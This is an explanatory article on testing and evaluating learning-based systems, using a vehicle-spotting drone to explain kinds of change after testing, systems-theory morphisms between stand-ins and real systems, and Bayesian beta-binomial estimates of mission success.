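# Bayesian methods and systems theory for testing systems that keep learning

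## Why is a system that keeps learning hard to test?

Test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for its purpose. Its methods developed around engines, aircraft and weapons, which change slowly once they leave the factory. A learning-based system is an engineered system with at least one component that learned its behaviour from data and may keep changing, such as a camera whose software learned from labelled photographs to pick out vehicles. Developers retrain such components, users take them to new places, and opponents study them, so a sound test result may describe the system poorly a few months later.

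*Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation* (Wach, Krometis and colleagues, 2022) proposes combining a mathematical theory of systems with Bayesian statistics to deal with this. The US Department of Defense funded the work, and military testers wrote much of the other literature on the subject, so the vocabulary is largely theirs.

### Developmental and operational testing

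Defence testers divide their work into developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specifications, usually while they are still building it. In operational testing, its intended users try it in conditions like those they will face. US law, which AcqNotes quotes in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" that determines whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

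The running example is a small drone modelled on the ones that Wach and colleagues flew. It hovers near a road with a camera, and image-recognition software marks each passing vehicle and alerts an operator. A developmental test might establish that the software marks nine out of ten vehicles in a set of stored images. In an operational test, soldiers who had no part in the design would fly the drone over a real road, in whatever weather they got, and find out whether they learned of an approaching vehicle in time to act. The drone could pass the developmental test but fail the operational one, for instance because it raised so many false alarms that the operator stopped looking.

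Both kinds of test are usually black-box tests. The testers give the system some inputs and compare its outputs with what they expected, without examining how it works inside. They cannot try every input, so they try a sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

Testers can often assume that a physical machine will behave predictably between the conditions they tested. An aircraft that flies well at 8,000 metres and at 10,000 metres will almost certainly fly well at 9,000, because its behaviour changes smoothly, and testers can use physics to predict where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testers cannot rely on this assumption for machine-learning models. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and failures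 may be scattered between the tested conditions, with no theory to predict where. Standard statistical test designs assume smooth behaviour between the chosen points, so they tend to make a learned component look more predictable than it is. The department therefore wants testers to measure worst-case performance separately from average performance, and to search deliberately for the worst cases.

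Black-box results can also hide why a system succeeded. The companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle whose vision software brakes at anything of a certain shade of red, whatever its shape. It would stop at every stop sign in the test. The drone could have a similar flaw. If nearly every vehicle in its training photographs stood on asphalt, the software might rely on the asphalt to recognize vehicles, and a test above a paved road would not reveal this.

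All of this applies even to a system that does not change. Ordinary testing also makes a second assumption, that the system in use is the same as the one tested and that the conditions of use are the ones the test sampled. This assumption is so familiar that few test reports state it. Machines that only age satisfy it well enough for years at a time, but learning-based systems can break it in four ways.

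### Four kinds of change

After the drone is tested, its developers may update the learned component, the operating conditions may shift, an adversary may adapt, or somebody may replace the hardware or software around the learned component. Wach (2021), in *Systems Theoretic T&E for Learning-Based Systems*, distinguished only external change (operating conditions and adversarial actions) from internal change (the system's own implementation). Separating all four changes is useful for judging the obvious remedy of freezing the model, in which developers stop all learning, ship one fixed version, and hope that its test results stay valid. Freezing prevents updates to the learned component, but the other three changes can still happen.

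Developers may update a model by retraining it on new data and issuing a new version, or they may let it adjust itself during use, which engineers call online or dynamic learning. A committee of the US National Academies observed in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that most current models do not learn in the field; developers train, test and then deploy them. Two years later, the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems still described dynamic learning as "not yet widespread". Wach and colleagues stress the self-adjusting form and describe learning-based systems as changing constantly, sometimes within fractions of a second, but the detector on their own drones was an off-the-shelf model that had finished its training beforehand.

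When a system learns in use, the guidebook says, a test gives "only a snapshot". The guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. Nobody may notice until the vehicle needs to cross a brown field. A system can also lose its training for rare but important situations because it gets no practice with them in everyday use, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

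Retraining is easier to manage because the testers know when the change took place. They respond with regression testing, repeating earlier tests whose results they know after a change in the design or the mission environment. In conventional software, they can often test only the modules that a programmer changed. Retraining changes numbers throughout a neural network, so its score on motorcycles may fall even if its score on trucks improves. More data usually helps, but the National Academies committee pointed out that corrupted or poisoned data can sharply reduce performance. Even retraining on the same data may produce a different model, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the US Department of Defense, tells testers to allow for this.

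Operating conditions can shift for a frozen model just as easily as for one that keeps learning. A frozen detector always returns the same answer for the same image, but the images it gets on the road change as snow falls, the sun drops lower, or dust settles on the lens. People also find new uses for old equipment. American forces acquired the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to hit buildings, and its operators later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles, which the original tests had not covered.

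Conditions can shift even when nothing new appears, because the mix of existing conditions can change. Testers call the frequency of different inputs and conditions in real use the operational profile. Suppose that the drone detects 95 of every 100 vehicles in daylight and 60 of every 100 at dusk. If nine in ten vehicles pass in daylight, it will detect 91.5 per cent of the traffic. If drivers change their habits and half of them pass at dusk, the figure drops to 77.5 per cent, even though the model, camera and road are the same. A test score is therefore hard to interpret without an operational profile, which depends on where the system is used and is outside the developers' control.

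Unlike the weather, an adversary looks for weak spots. People who want to get a truck past the drone unseen can cover it with patches or camouflage patterns that confuse an image-recognition model but not a human observer. If that works, they will do it again, and a failure that was rare in the test will become common. Freezing the system may make this worse. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems lists predictable responses to enemy action as a disadvantage of static systems, and warns that a fielded system may be open to exploitation because its makers left out dynamic learning. Freezing does prevent anyone from poisoning later training data, since there is no later training, but it doesn't remove the effects of data poisoned before the freeze.

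Replacing the equipment around the model can change the model's input, and sometimes the model itself, even though it looks like the most harmless of the four changes. The maker might fit a new camera, or the army might buy a cheaper airframe. Wach and colleagues placed two drones side by side above the same street at the same time of day, one with a 5-megapixel camera and one with a 21-megapixel camera, and the images differed visibly although the detector was the same. Engineers may also compress the model or convert it to another format to fit it onto a smaller processor, and the Department of Defense manual requires testers to consider how this affects performance. A developer could still truthfully call such a model frozen, because it was not trained further.

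In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) argued that systems that learn may have no "end of test phase". They suggested licensing machines roughly as governments license drivers. A reconnaissance drone might first earn a licence for light winds over flat ground, then one for stronger winds or obstructed ground but not both together, and eventually a general licence, with periodic recertification if it keeps learning. The 2024 manual makes part of this thinking official procedure by requiring test plans to identify which aspects of performance are changing and how the changes relate to earlier testing. It leaves testers to work out that relation, which is difficult because they can rarely start again after every change and can't assume that the old results still apply.

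### Why testers rely on stand-ins

Testing differs from real use even before anything has changed, because it often relies on surrogates. A simulation or a prototype can be a surrogate for the real system, and a staged scenario can be a surrogate for the real mission. Wach and colleagues give the example of a Mars spacecraft, which engineers test in a desert on Earth because they cannot test it on Mars first. Engineers may also lack the real system, since much testing takes place before the final version exists. The drone's mission is to notice attackers, but there are no real attackers during tests, so the team counted passing cars instead.

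Surrogates usually come in a series. *Bayesian-methods for Test & Evaluation of Learning-Based Systems* (Acquisition Innovation Research Center, 2022), the slides for the drone project, lays out a sequence that starts with the off-the-shelf detector applied to a simulated soccer match. The detector then moves to simulated cars, to real cars with a prototype drone, and to real cars with a production model. The sequence ends with the fielded drone on its real mission, which the slides describe as the only stage that gives full knowledge of the system. Military aviation uses a similar sequence, from computer models through small uncrewed aircraft to modified fighters.

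The more closely a test resembles the real mission, the more it costs and the riskier it is. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends testing with surrogates, but acknowledges that their limited realism may mean the results are not meaningful in every situation. The guidebook also recommends that testing continue after a system enters service, partly because many of the most serious failures are too rare to show up beforehand. Testers can then observe the system on real missions, but they still need surrogates if it keeps changing. Once developers update a drone, for example, last month's version is a surrogate for the one now flying.

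### Systems theory and Bayesian statistics

The phrase "systems theory" has two meanings in this field. Safety engineers often use it to mean System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards. An STPA team lists the losses it wants to prevent, draws the control loops between people and machines, and looks for commands that could lead to harm, including commands that come too late or not at all. According to the Department of Defense, one team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews and before the flight test, and found 50 more safety-critical issues. However, STPA gives qualitative results and does not directly produce probabilities.

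The systems theory that Wach and colleagues use is a branch of mathematics that A. Wayne Wymore, Mihajlo Mesarovic and Bernard Zeigler developed in different versions. It aims to describe any system precisely enough to compare it with another. Cody and Beling explain in *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning* (2021) that in Mesarovic's version, a system is a relation on sets. For the drone, one set could hold all possible camera images and another all possible alerts, and the system would be the collection of image-and-alert pairs that can occur together. A simulation is also a collection of pairs, so a mathematician can state exactly which features it shares with the drone system. A mapping that preserves such features is called a morphism.

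The other half is Bayesian statistics, which uses a probability distribution to describe how confident people are about the possible values of an unknown quantity, such as the share of vehicles that the drone will detect on its mission. The prior is the distribution before the test results are in. The engineers might think, from their simulations, that the share lies between 70 and 95 per cent, most plausibly near 85. In the test, the drone misses 12 of 40 vehicles, a detection rate of 70 per cent. The posterior is the distribution updated with those results. It will lie lower than the prior, between what the engineers expected and what they saw, and it can serve as the prior for the next test.

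Bayesian methods let engineers use old evidence in a new judgement, but if the engineers are too confident at the start, a run of failures will hardly change their conclusion. *Bayesian Methods*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, instructs programmes to avoid priors so strong that they learn almost nothing from the operational test. This warning matters more for a system that has changed since its earlier tests, because those tests may have been good evidence about a version that no longer exists.

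The combined approach is meant to answer two questions: how similar the test is to the mission, given that both the drone and the road may be stand-ins, and what the results justify believing about success on the mission. Each half of the approach needs the other. The relevance of forty observations of cars on a suburban street to an attacker crossing a guarded field depends on how similar the two situations are, and observing more cars on the same street can't establish that similarity.

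## When is one system a valid stand-in for another?

Engineers who want to compare a test drone with the fielded one need a description of both that covers how they learn as well as how they detect vehicles. *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning* contains such a description. In it, a learning system is a relation on six sets:

S ⊂ A × D × Θ × H × X × Y

X is the set of possible inputs, such as camera images, and Y is the set of possible outputs, such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle". D contains the training data, examples that pair an input with an output. A is the learning algorithm. Θ (theta) contains the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. H contains the hypotheses, the rules for turning an input into an output, one for each setting of the parameters.

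### Learning and prediction

Two stages connect these sets. In the learning stage, the algorithm turns data into parameters (A: D → Θ). In the prediction stage, the system uses those parameters to turn an input into an output (H: Θ × X → Y). The parameters are the only link between the stages. A data set d, an input x and an output y belong together if the algorithm produces some parameter setting θ from d and the system uses θ to turn x into y. Cody and Beling give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that learns to plan its path. Its inputs are readings from accelerometers, cameras and radar, its outputs are flight paths, and its training data are sets of readings paired with flight paths.

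In an ordinary black-box test, the testers vary x and observe y. They hold d fixed, usually without thinking about it, so they examine only the prediction stage. *Mesarovician Abstract Learning Systems* (Cody, 2021) describes three levels of detail at which an analyst can view a learning system. At the first, the analyst sees only that the system turns data and inputs into outputs, and can do "little more than the analysis of correlation between inputs and outputs". At the second, the analyst separates the learning stage from the prediction stage. At the third, the analyst divides the learning algorithm into a goal, which scores each parameter setting against the data, and a search procedure, which uses the scores to choose a setting.

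The four kinds of change affect different parts of this description. When developers retrain the drone's detector, they change d, and the algorithm produces a new θ. They may also change A. If the drone learns in use, A keeps running after delivery.

A shift in operating conditions changes which inputs reach a frozen detector and how often, but not the detector's algorithm, data or parameters. Cody and Beling call a difference structural if the sets X or Y differ, and behavioural if the sets are the same but the probabilities differ. More traffic at dusk is a behavioural change, because the same kinds of image arrive in a different mix. If the army starts counting motorcycles as vehicles, that is also a behavioural change, because the correct answer for some images has changed.

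An adversary can act on either stage, by choosing an x that the detector gets wrong or by slipping bad examples into d before the next round of training. Replacing equipment can be structural. For example, a 21-megapixel camera produces images that a 5-megapixel camera can't, so the set X changes. If engineers compress the model to fit a smaller processor, they alter Θ or H directly, without running A.

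Structural differences often matter in only one direction. In one of Cody and Beling's examples, one aircraft has radar and another doesn't. Engineers can convert the first aircraft's inputs into the second's by deleting the radar readings, but they can't do the reverse. Similarly, testers can shrink a 21-megapixel image to imitate the cheaper of the two cameras, but they can't recover detail that the cheaper camera never recorded. Behavioural differences are easier to measure. Cody and Beling measure them with a "transfer distance" between probability distributions, which helps testers decide how far to discount old results.

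### Five levels of knowledge

Testers rarely know everything in the six-set description. For example, they may have a supplier's drone but no access to its algorithm or training data. Systems theorists therefore rank descriptions by how much they contain. *Introduction to Iterative System Computational Foundations and DEVS* (Zeigler, 2019) lists five specification levels, each including something that the levels below it leave out. The drone in the table takes one image per second and sends an alert if it detects a vehicle in two successive images.

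| Specification level | What it adds | What engineers know about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Input/output frame | Which inputs they can supply and which outputs they can measure over time | Images go in and alerts come out, once per second |
| Input/output relation | Which outputs can accompany each input | A single image of a car sometimes leads to an alert and sometimes does not |
| Input/output function | The starting state, which makes the output unique | The image leads to an alert if the drone also detected a vehicle one second earlier |
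| System with states | How inputs change the state, and which output each state gives | The drone counts successive detections and sends an alert when the count reaches two |
| Network of components | The parts and how they connect | A camera feeds a detector, which feeds a counter, which feeds a radio |

A state is whatever the system carries over from the past that affects what it does next. The drone's count is a state. So are the charge in its battery and, if it learns in use, its current parameters.

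Zeigler has also published versions with seven or eight levels, which divide the last two more finely. For the drone project, Wach reduced the hierarchy to three levels: the mission, the functional architecture and the physical implementation. These correspond roughly to black, grey and white boxes. The drone's team knew the functional architecture fully and the physical implementation only in part.

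Going down the hierarchy is straightforward, because an engineer who knows the components and connections can work out the behaviour, for example by running a simulation. Going up is harder, because many structures can produce the same behaviour. *Conjoining Wymore's Systems Theoretic Framework and the DEVS Modeling Formalism* (Wach, Zeigler and Salado, 2021) notes that engineers can recover a unique structure from behaviour only in special circumstances, which the theory calls justifying conditions.

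### Experimental frames

A stand-in can be good for one purpose and useless for another. Zeigler handles this with the experimental frame, which specifies what people measure in a system and under what conditions. Someone studying how lightning starts forest fires might choose lightning, rain, wind and smoke as variables. A more refined frame would add vegetation moisture and the amount of unburned material.

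The purpose determines the frame. *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V* (Zeigler and Sarjoughian, 2002) compares two frames for the same forest. Firefighters fighting a fire enter the current fuel, wind and terrain, and want a detailed map of where the fire will be after, say, five hours. Planners who want to prevent fires enter a range of possible weather, try different firebreaks, and may only want to know whether the fire reaches the houses. A simulation could be good enough for the planners but draw maps too crude for the firefighters.

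Engineers can build a frame as test equipment with three parts. A generator supplies inputs, an acceptor checks that conditions stay within the intended limits, and a transducer observes and analyses the outputs. For the drone, the generator might be a schedule of cars driving past. The acceptor might be a wind gauge and a light meter that stop the test if wind or light goes outside set limits, and the transducer might be a program that compares the alerts with a log of the cars.

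If a simulation matches the drone in a wide frame, such as all weathers, it also matches it in a narrower one, such as dry days, because narrowing the frame only removes conditions. A match on dry days does not guarantee a match in all weathers. Zeigler and Sarjoughian point out that valid models are easier to find for narrow frames, so a claim that a simulation "has been validated" means little unless its makers also state the frame.

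### Mapping one system onto another

The main tool for comparing two systems at the same specification level is the morphism, a mapping that preserves stated features. For systems with states, the most useful kind is the homomorphism.

Wymore described such a system by five items: its states, its inputs, its outputs, a next-state function N and a readout function R. N gives the state that follows from a state s and an input i, and R gives the output that goes with each state. Suppose that a simpler system has the functions N′ and R′. To map the original system onto the simpler one, an engineer needs a mapping h for states, a mapping g for inputs and a mapping k for outputs. Together they form a homomorphism if, for every state s and input i,

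h(N(s, i)) = N′(h(s), g(i)) and k(R(s)) = R′(h(s)).

The equation on the left requires that letting the original system take a step and then mapping its new state gives the same state as mapping the old state first and then letting the simpler system take a step. The equation on the right requires matching states to give matching outputs.

Wach, Zeigler and Salado use a flashlight as their example. One version has three states (off, dim and bright) and a button for each, while a simpler version is only dark or lit. "Off" maps to "dark", "dim" and "bright" both map to "lit", and the dim and bright buttons both correspond to the simpler flashlight's "on" button. If the three-state flashlight is dim and someone presses "bright", it becomes bright, which maps to "lit". Mapping "dim" to "lit" first and then pressing "on" also gives "lit". The two results match for the other eight combinations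 of state and button too, so the simpler flashlight is a valid stand-in for anyone who only cares whether there is light.

Now suppose the real flashlight has a fault and switches itself off if someone presses "bright" while it is hot. Describing it now requires a fourth state, "bright and hot", which looks the same as "bright" from outside and also maps to "lit". If someone presses "bright" in this state, the real flashlight goes dark but the simpler flashlight stays lit, so the mapping is no longer a homomorphism. Testers who always let the flashlight cool between trials would never see the difference.

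If the equations hold for a single step, they hold for any number of steps, because the states match at the start and each step preserves the match. In Zeigler and Sarjoughian's illustration, whenever a model passes through states a, b, c and d, a simulator passes through corresponding states A, B, C and D. The simulator may take many small computing steps to get from B to C, as long as it reaches C.

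A homomorphism can merge states, as the simpler flashlight merged "dim" and "bright". If the mapping is one-to-one, it merges no states and is an isomorphism. Isomorphic systems may still be physically different. *Study of Equivalence in Systems Engineering within the Frame of Verification* (Wach, 2022) gives the example of a mechanical spring and an electric circuit, which can obey the same equations.

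Some definitions in this literature are less strict. Cody and Beling's published definition requires mappings between the two systems' inputs and between their outputs, but has no separate condition for states. Cody (2022), in *Homomorphisms Between Transfer, Multi-Task, and Meta-Learning Systems*, proves that systems are homomorphic by showing that each component set of one maps onto the corresponding set of the other. That is enough for sorting learning systems into families, which was the purpose of the work, but too weak for testing. For example, a detector that marks every vehicle and a faulty one that marks everything except vehicles take the same images and give the same two answers, so their sets map onto each other. Testers need the version that also compares what the systems do with each input.

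### Why matching structure implies matching behaviour

*Formalizing the Representativeness of Verification Models using Morphisms* (Wach, Beling and Salado, 2022) gives an even simpler example with three systems. The first has one block, which multiplies its input by 4. The second has two blocks in series, each of which multiplies by 2. The third has a block that multiplies by ½, followed by one that multiplies by 8. All three systems multiply any input by 4, so that 3 becomes 12, for example. They therefore behave identically although their components differ.

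A morphism at one specification level implies morphisms at all the levels below it. If two systems have matching components and connections, their states must match as they run. If their states match, their outputs must match. The blocks show that the reverse does not hold, since three different networks produce the same outputs.

The differences between these systems can matter once their blocks change. Suppose all the blocks become hot, and heat makes each one add 1 to its output. For an input of 1, the single block now gives 4 + 1 = 5. In the system with two doubling blocks, the first gives 3 and the second gives 7. In the third system, the first block gives 1.5 and the second gives 13. The three systems gave identical outputs before the change, so nobody could have predicted from those outputs that heat would affect them differently.

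### Permitted differences

Two systems can have the same form but different parameters, meaning any numerical properties, not only those that a learning algorithm sets. A parameter morphism maps one system's parameters to the other's, showing how the systems differ. In an example from Wach, Beling and Salado, one block multiplies its inputs by 4 and another multiplies them by 2, so the inputs 1, 2 and 4 become 4, 8 and 16 in the first block and 2, 4 and 8 in the second. Because both blocks multiply by a constant, an engineer can use either one to learn about the other by doubling or halving its outputs.

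They also compare two flashlights that share the same on-and-off behaviour. One gives 1,000 lumens of yellow light and the other 200 lumens of blue light. One switch responds to a push of 0.5 newtons and the other to a twist of 0.5 newton-metres. An engineer testing the on-and-off logic could accept all these differences. If the test is whether a walker can see the path, the fivefold difference in brightness would probably rule out the dimmer flashlight. The parameter morphism only records the differences. The engineer still has to use the experimental frame to help decide whether they are acceptable.

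Some such limit is necessary because too many systems can stand in for a design if only behaviour has to match. Wach's candidate models for testing a flashlight included a blue light, fireflies, a dry-bag containing fireflies, a submarine with a yellow light and a pizza. The dissertation that came out of this work, *Study of Equivalence in Systems Engineering within the Frame of Verification* (2023), notes that a design may have infinitely many equivalents unless engineers set bounding conditions. It proposes two sets of these conditions. The first specifies which required behaviour is being tested, such as producing yellow light or resisting water. The second specifies what kind of morphism must connect the stand-in to the design, from a homomorphism between the overall systems up to an exact match of components and parameters.

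For the drone, such a record might permit a different airframe and any camera with at least 5 megapixels, but require the same detector, the same alert rule and the same flying height to within five metres. The dissertation contrasts this approach with the common practice of asking for a stand-in of "low", "medium" or "high" fidelity. Engineers often choose the level before the final product exists, so they have nothing to compare the stand-in with.

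### Replicative, predictive and structural validity

Zeigler and Sarjoughian distinguish three kinds of validity, which correspond to specification levels. Each kind depends on whether someone could tell the model and the real system apart within a given experimental frame.

A model has replicative validity if its outputs agree with the system's, "within acceptable tolerance", in every experiment that the frame allows. This is agreement at the level of the input/output relation. A drone simulation would have replicative validity if it produced the alerts that the real drone can produce for each staged drive-past.

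Predictive validity also requires the model to forecast behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Engineers must first put the model into a state that corresponds to the system's current state, which is why predictive validity belongs to the level of the input/output function. A simulation that always starts with a full battery and a detection count of zero cannot forecast what a drone will do halfway through a flight.

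Structural validity requires the model to reproduce how the system gets from one state to the next, step by step and component by component. It corresponds to the two most detailed levels, and a homomorphism at those levels can establish it.

All three are distinct from detail. Zeigler and Sarjoughian warn that a very detailed model, though often assumed to be accurate, can be badly wrong if some of its components work differently from the real ones. A simulated street with realistic leaves and reflections may still have the wrong pattern of sensor noise. A crude model can be just as valid as an elaborate one within a narrow frame, and it takes fewer resources to run.

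If the developers have only added data and retrained since last month, last month's drone has the same algorithm, kind of hypotheses and components as this month's. As a stand-in, it has the right structure but the wrong state, because its parameters are out of date. A rival manufacturer's drone may instead give the right outputs today with a different structure inside.

### Two detectors that agree until the next update

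Two invented, simplified detectors illustrate the second case. Each gives every object in view a size score and reports a vehicle if the score reaches a threshold, which is the detector's only parameter. Each learned its threshold from the same six examples: three non-vehicles, with scores of 2, 3 and 4, and three vehicles, with scores of 6, 7 and 8.

The two detectors have different learning algorithms. The averaging detector puts its threshold halfway between the average scores of the non-vehicles and the vehicles. The boundary detector puts its threshold halfway between the scores of the highest-scoring non-vehicle and the lowest-scoring vehicle. The developers then give each detector one more training example, a correctly labelled truck with a score of 15.

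| | Averaging detector | Boundary detector |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold before the update | (3 + 7) ÷ 2 = 5 | (4 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5 |
| Threshold after the update | (3 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6 | (4 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5 |
| Small car with a score of 5.5, before | Detected | Detected |
| Small car with a score of 5.5, after | Missed | Detected |

Before the update, the detectors apply the same rule with the same threshold, so they agree on every possible input, and more test images would not have revealed a difference. The truck raises the average vehicle score from 7 to 9, so the averaging detector becomes stricter and starts to miss small cars. The boundary detector does not change, because the truck's score is far from the boundary.

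In the six-set description, the detectors share D, Θ, H, X and Y, have reached the same parameter, and differ only in A. To compare them as systems with states, we can treat the accumulated training data as the state and a new example as an input that changes it. The two starting states give identical answers, so it is natural to match them. But no homomorphism can do this while leaving inputs and outputs unchanged, because it would also have to match the states after the truck, and those give different answers for the small car.

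Two systems that produce the same outputs now may therefore behave differently later. This matters less for a frozen model, because it no longer learns, although hidden states elsewhere in the drone can still cause unexpected behavior. If developers will retrain the system, good agreement between it and the stand-in is evidence only about the current version.

Testers who can't inspect the algorithm could rehearse an update by giving both detectors the same new training data and testing again whether they agree. In effect, this widens the experimental frame so that the generator supplies training data as well as images. But a rehearsal only covers the update that the testers try. If the extra vehicle had scored 7 instead of 15, both thresholds would have stayed at 5 and the testers would not have found the difference.

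An engineer who can read the two algorithms will see the difference without running any test. This example illustrates one of the aims in Wach's 2021 slides, which was to find out whether governments could test less, or gain more confidence, by buying greater rights to a supplier's data and models. It suggests that access to the learning stage is more valuable the more a system will change.

### Noisy and complicated systems

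The main objection is that exact morphisms rarely hold for real learned components, because the equations must be true for every state and every input. A 5-megapixel colour image consists of about 15 million numbers, and two detectors that give different answers for even one possible image are not exactly equivalent. Camera noise makes exact equivalence harder still, since two photographs of the same parked car are never quite the same.

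The people who developed the theory for testing acknowledge its limits. Wach considered using small robots and drones in the work on equivalence, but set them aside with the remark "There be dragons" and used simple, discrete and deterministic systems instead. Wach, Zeigler and Salado say the version of Wymore's theory they build on is also discrete and deterministic. They add that engineers can model any system in discrete steps, but that the error may grow until the model is useless. Even for ordinary simulators, Zeigler and Sarjoughian found it "difficult or impossible" to formally prove a homomorphism if the system is large and complex.

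Wach and colleagues treat equivalence between learning-based systems as a matter of degree. They describe their two drones as almost exactly equivalent at the level of the mission and less equivalent at the level of the equipment. This is sensible, but they give no scale for measuring the degrees. Cody and Beling doubt that a natural scale exists, because structural similarity is "not measurable in the same way as behavioral similarity".

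Control theorists use a relation called approximate bisimulation, which allows the two systems' outputs to differ slightly. It pairs states of one system with states of the other. The outputs of paired states must differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, and whenever either system takes a step, the other must be able to take a step that leaves them in paired states again. If such a pairing exists and the systems start in paired states, each can follow the other within the tolerance for as long as they run.

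The second requirement, about steps, is harder to meet, because errors can build up even when each step is nearly right. Suppose a simulation of the drone's flight adds an error of up to 1 centimetre at each step. If the drone's stabilizer halves any existing error at every step, the total never exceeds 2 centimetres. If errors carry over unchanged, the total can reach 50 centimetres after 50 steps. If each step enlarges the existing error by a tenth, the total can exceed 11 metres over the same 50 steps. Approximate matching therefore works well for systems that damp out disturbances, as many flight controllers are designed to do. A detector that trains itself on its own earlier answers may instead amplify errors, since an early mistake can lead to more.

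Tolerances also suit continuous outputs, such as a position that can be off by a centimetre, better than binary ones, such as an alert that either occurs or doesn't. A tiny change in an image can reverse a detector's answer, so engineers are unlikely to be able to show that two detectors nearly agree on every possible image. They can more realistically show that the detectors agree with high probability on the images that a particular experimental frame produces.

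That leads to the probabilistic reply, in which the morphism preserves probabilities instead of definite outcomes. Wach's slides include a two-state system that should turn on a light when it detects an object, and it moves between its states with certain probabilities. Similarly, a drone is either quiet or alerting, and when a vehicle passes, it moves from quiet to alerting with some probability.

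A detailed model of the drone would have two quiet states, "quiet by day" and "quiet at dusk". An engineer can merge them into a single "quiet" state without loss only if both lead to an alert with the same probability. The drone's detection rate is 95 per cent by day and 60 per cent at dusk, so merging them loses information. The merged model can still give the right average in a frame that fixes the mix of traffic, but it is no longer valid when the mix changes. The engineer can either keep the merged model and state the frame, or keep both quiet states and have a model that stays valid when the traffic changes.

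The learning stage needs similar treatment. Cody and Beling write A as a function that turns each data set into one parameter setting, but training often involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different settings. Engineers can treat the random choices as a further input or replace the single result with a probability distribution over results. Two learning stages would then be equivalent if they produced good and bad detectors at the same rates from the same data. Checking this would require many training runs, which is practical for a small detector but takes a lot of computation for a large one.

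Zeigler and Sarjoughian's "acceptable tolerance" leaves open how to define agreement. *The Bayesian Validation Metric* presents a probabilistic framework in which users supply their own definition of agreement between a model and data. For the drone, one user might compare overall detection rates, while another might require the stand-in to miss the same vehicles as the real system. Two drones that each miss one vehicle in ten agree perfectly under the first definition, but they may hardly agree under the second if one misses motorcycles and the other misses white vans.

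These replies make morphisms usable for noisy systems, but they change how engineers establish them. Engineers could prove the flashlight's homomorphism on paper by checking nine combinations of state and button. They can do the same for the drone's alert rule, which is ordinary software with a handful of states. When a proof isn't feasible, Zeigler and Sarjoughian still recommend using the homomorphism to choose which combinations of state and input to test. The detector's mapping, however, contains probabilities, such as the chance that the fielded drone detects a vehicle that the prototype detected. Engineers can't find these probabilities in a design document, so they have to estimate them from a limited number of trials.

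## How do test results become a probability of mission success?

Suppose the testers stage 20 missions for the drone. In 18, the operator learns of the approaching vehicle in time, and in two the warning comes too late or not at all. The observed success rate is 90 per cent, but a drone with a true rate of 80 or 95 per cent could easily have produced the same result. Bayesian statistics turns the 18 successes and 2 failures into a probability distribution over the true rate.

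### The beta-binomial update

Call the unknown success rate p. If p is the same in every trial and the trials do not influence each other, the probability of any particular sequence with s successes and f failures is

p^s × (1 − p)^f.

Statisticians call this expression the likelihood when they treat the results as known and p as unknown. They also need a prior for p, and the usual choice is a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its height at p is proportional to

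p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

Bayes' theorem tells them to multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale the result so that the total probability is 1. When they multiply, the exponents add up:

p^(α + s − 1) × (1 − p)^(β + f − 1).

The posterior is also a beta distribution. Testers only have to add the number of successes, s, to the prior's first parameter and the number of failures, f, to its second, so a Beta(α, β) prior becomes a Beta(α + s, β + f) posterior. The mean of a Beta(α, β) distribution is α ÷ (α + β).

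A tester with no firm expectations might start from Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, which treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 18 successes and 2 failures, the distribution becomes Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 19 ÷ 22 = 0.864. The mean is a little below the observed 0.90 because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data.

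Freeman and Wach (2023), who developed the approach for the drone project, choose α and β in a more intuitive way in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*. The tester picks a best guess for p and a weight N, the number of trials the guess should count as. Then α is the guess times N, and β is N minus α. In their illustration, the guess is 0.4 and the true rate is 0.7, and the estimate approaches 0.7 as results arrive.

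How fast that happens depends on N. If the drone's testers had guessed 0.4 with a weight of 10, their prior would be Beta(4, 6), and the 20 staged missions would raise the mean to 0.73. With a weight of 100, the mean would only reach 0.48, even though the drone succeeded in 18 of the 20 missions.

### Success rate, requirement and next mission

A commander who asks how good the drone is could want to know its success rate, the probability that it meets a requirement, or the probability that it will succeed next time. People often confuse these quantities because all three are numbers between 0 and 1.

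The estimated success rate is 0.864, the mean of Beta(19, 3), but twenty trials do not determine it precisely. The posterior gives a 95 per cent probability that the rate lies between 0.70 and 0.97, a range called a credible interval. It also gives a 95 per cent probability that the rate exceeds about 0.73, which is a one-sided credible bound.

The probability that the drone meets a requirement is the share of the posterior above the required rate. If the army requires a success rate of 0.80, that share is 0.82. If it requires 0.90, the share is only 0.35, although the drone succeeded in exactly 90 per cent of its trials. The uniform prior assigned a 10 per cent probability to rates above 0.90, and 20 trials were too few to raise it very far.

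The probability that the next mission succeeds is an average over all possible rates, each weighted by its posterior probability. For a single mission this equals the mean, 0.864, which is one reason why people mix up the two quantities. They separate when success requires several things to go right. If the drone has to warn the operator of five vehicles in a row, it is tempting to calculate 0.864^5 = 0.48. The correct answer is

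(19/22) × (20/23) × (21/24) × (22/25) × (23/26) = 0.51.

Each fraction is the probability of the next success given all the earlier ones. If the drone warns of the first vehicle, that success is evidence that the drone is reliable, so the estimate for the second vehicle rises from 19/22 to 20/23, and so on. Multiplying 0.864 by itself would be correct only if the testers knew the success rate exactly.

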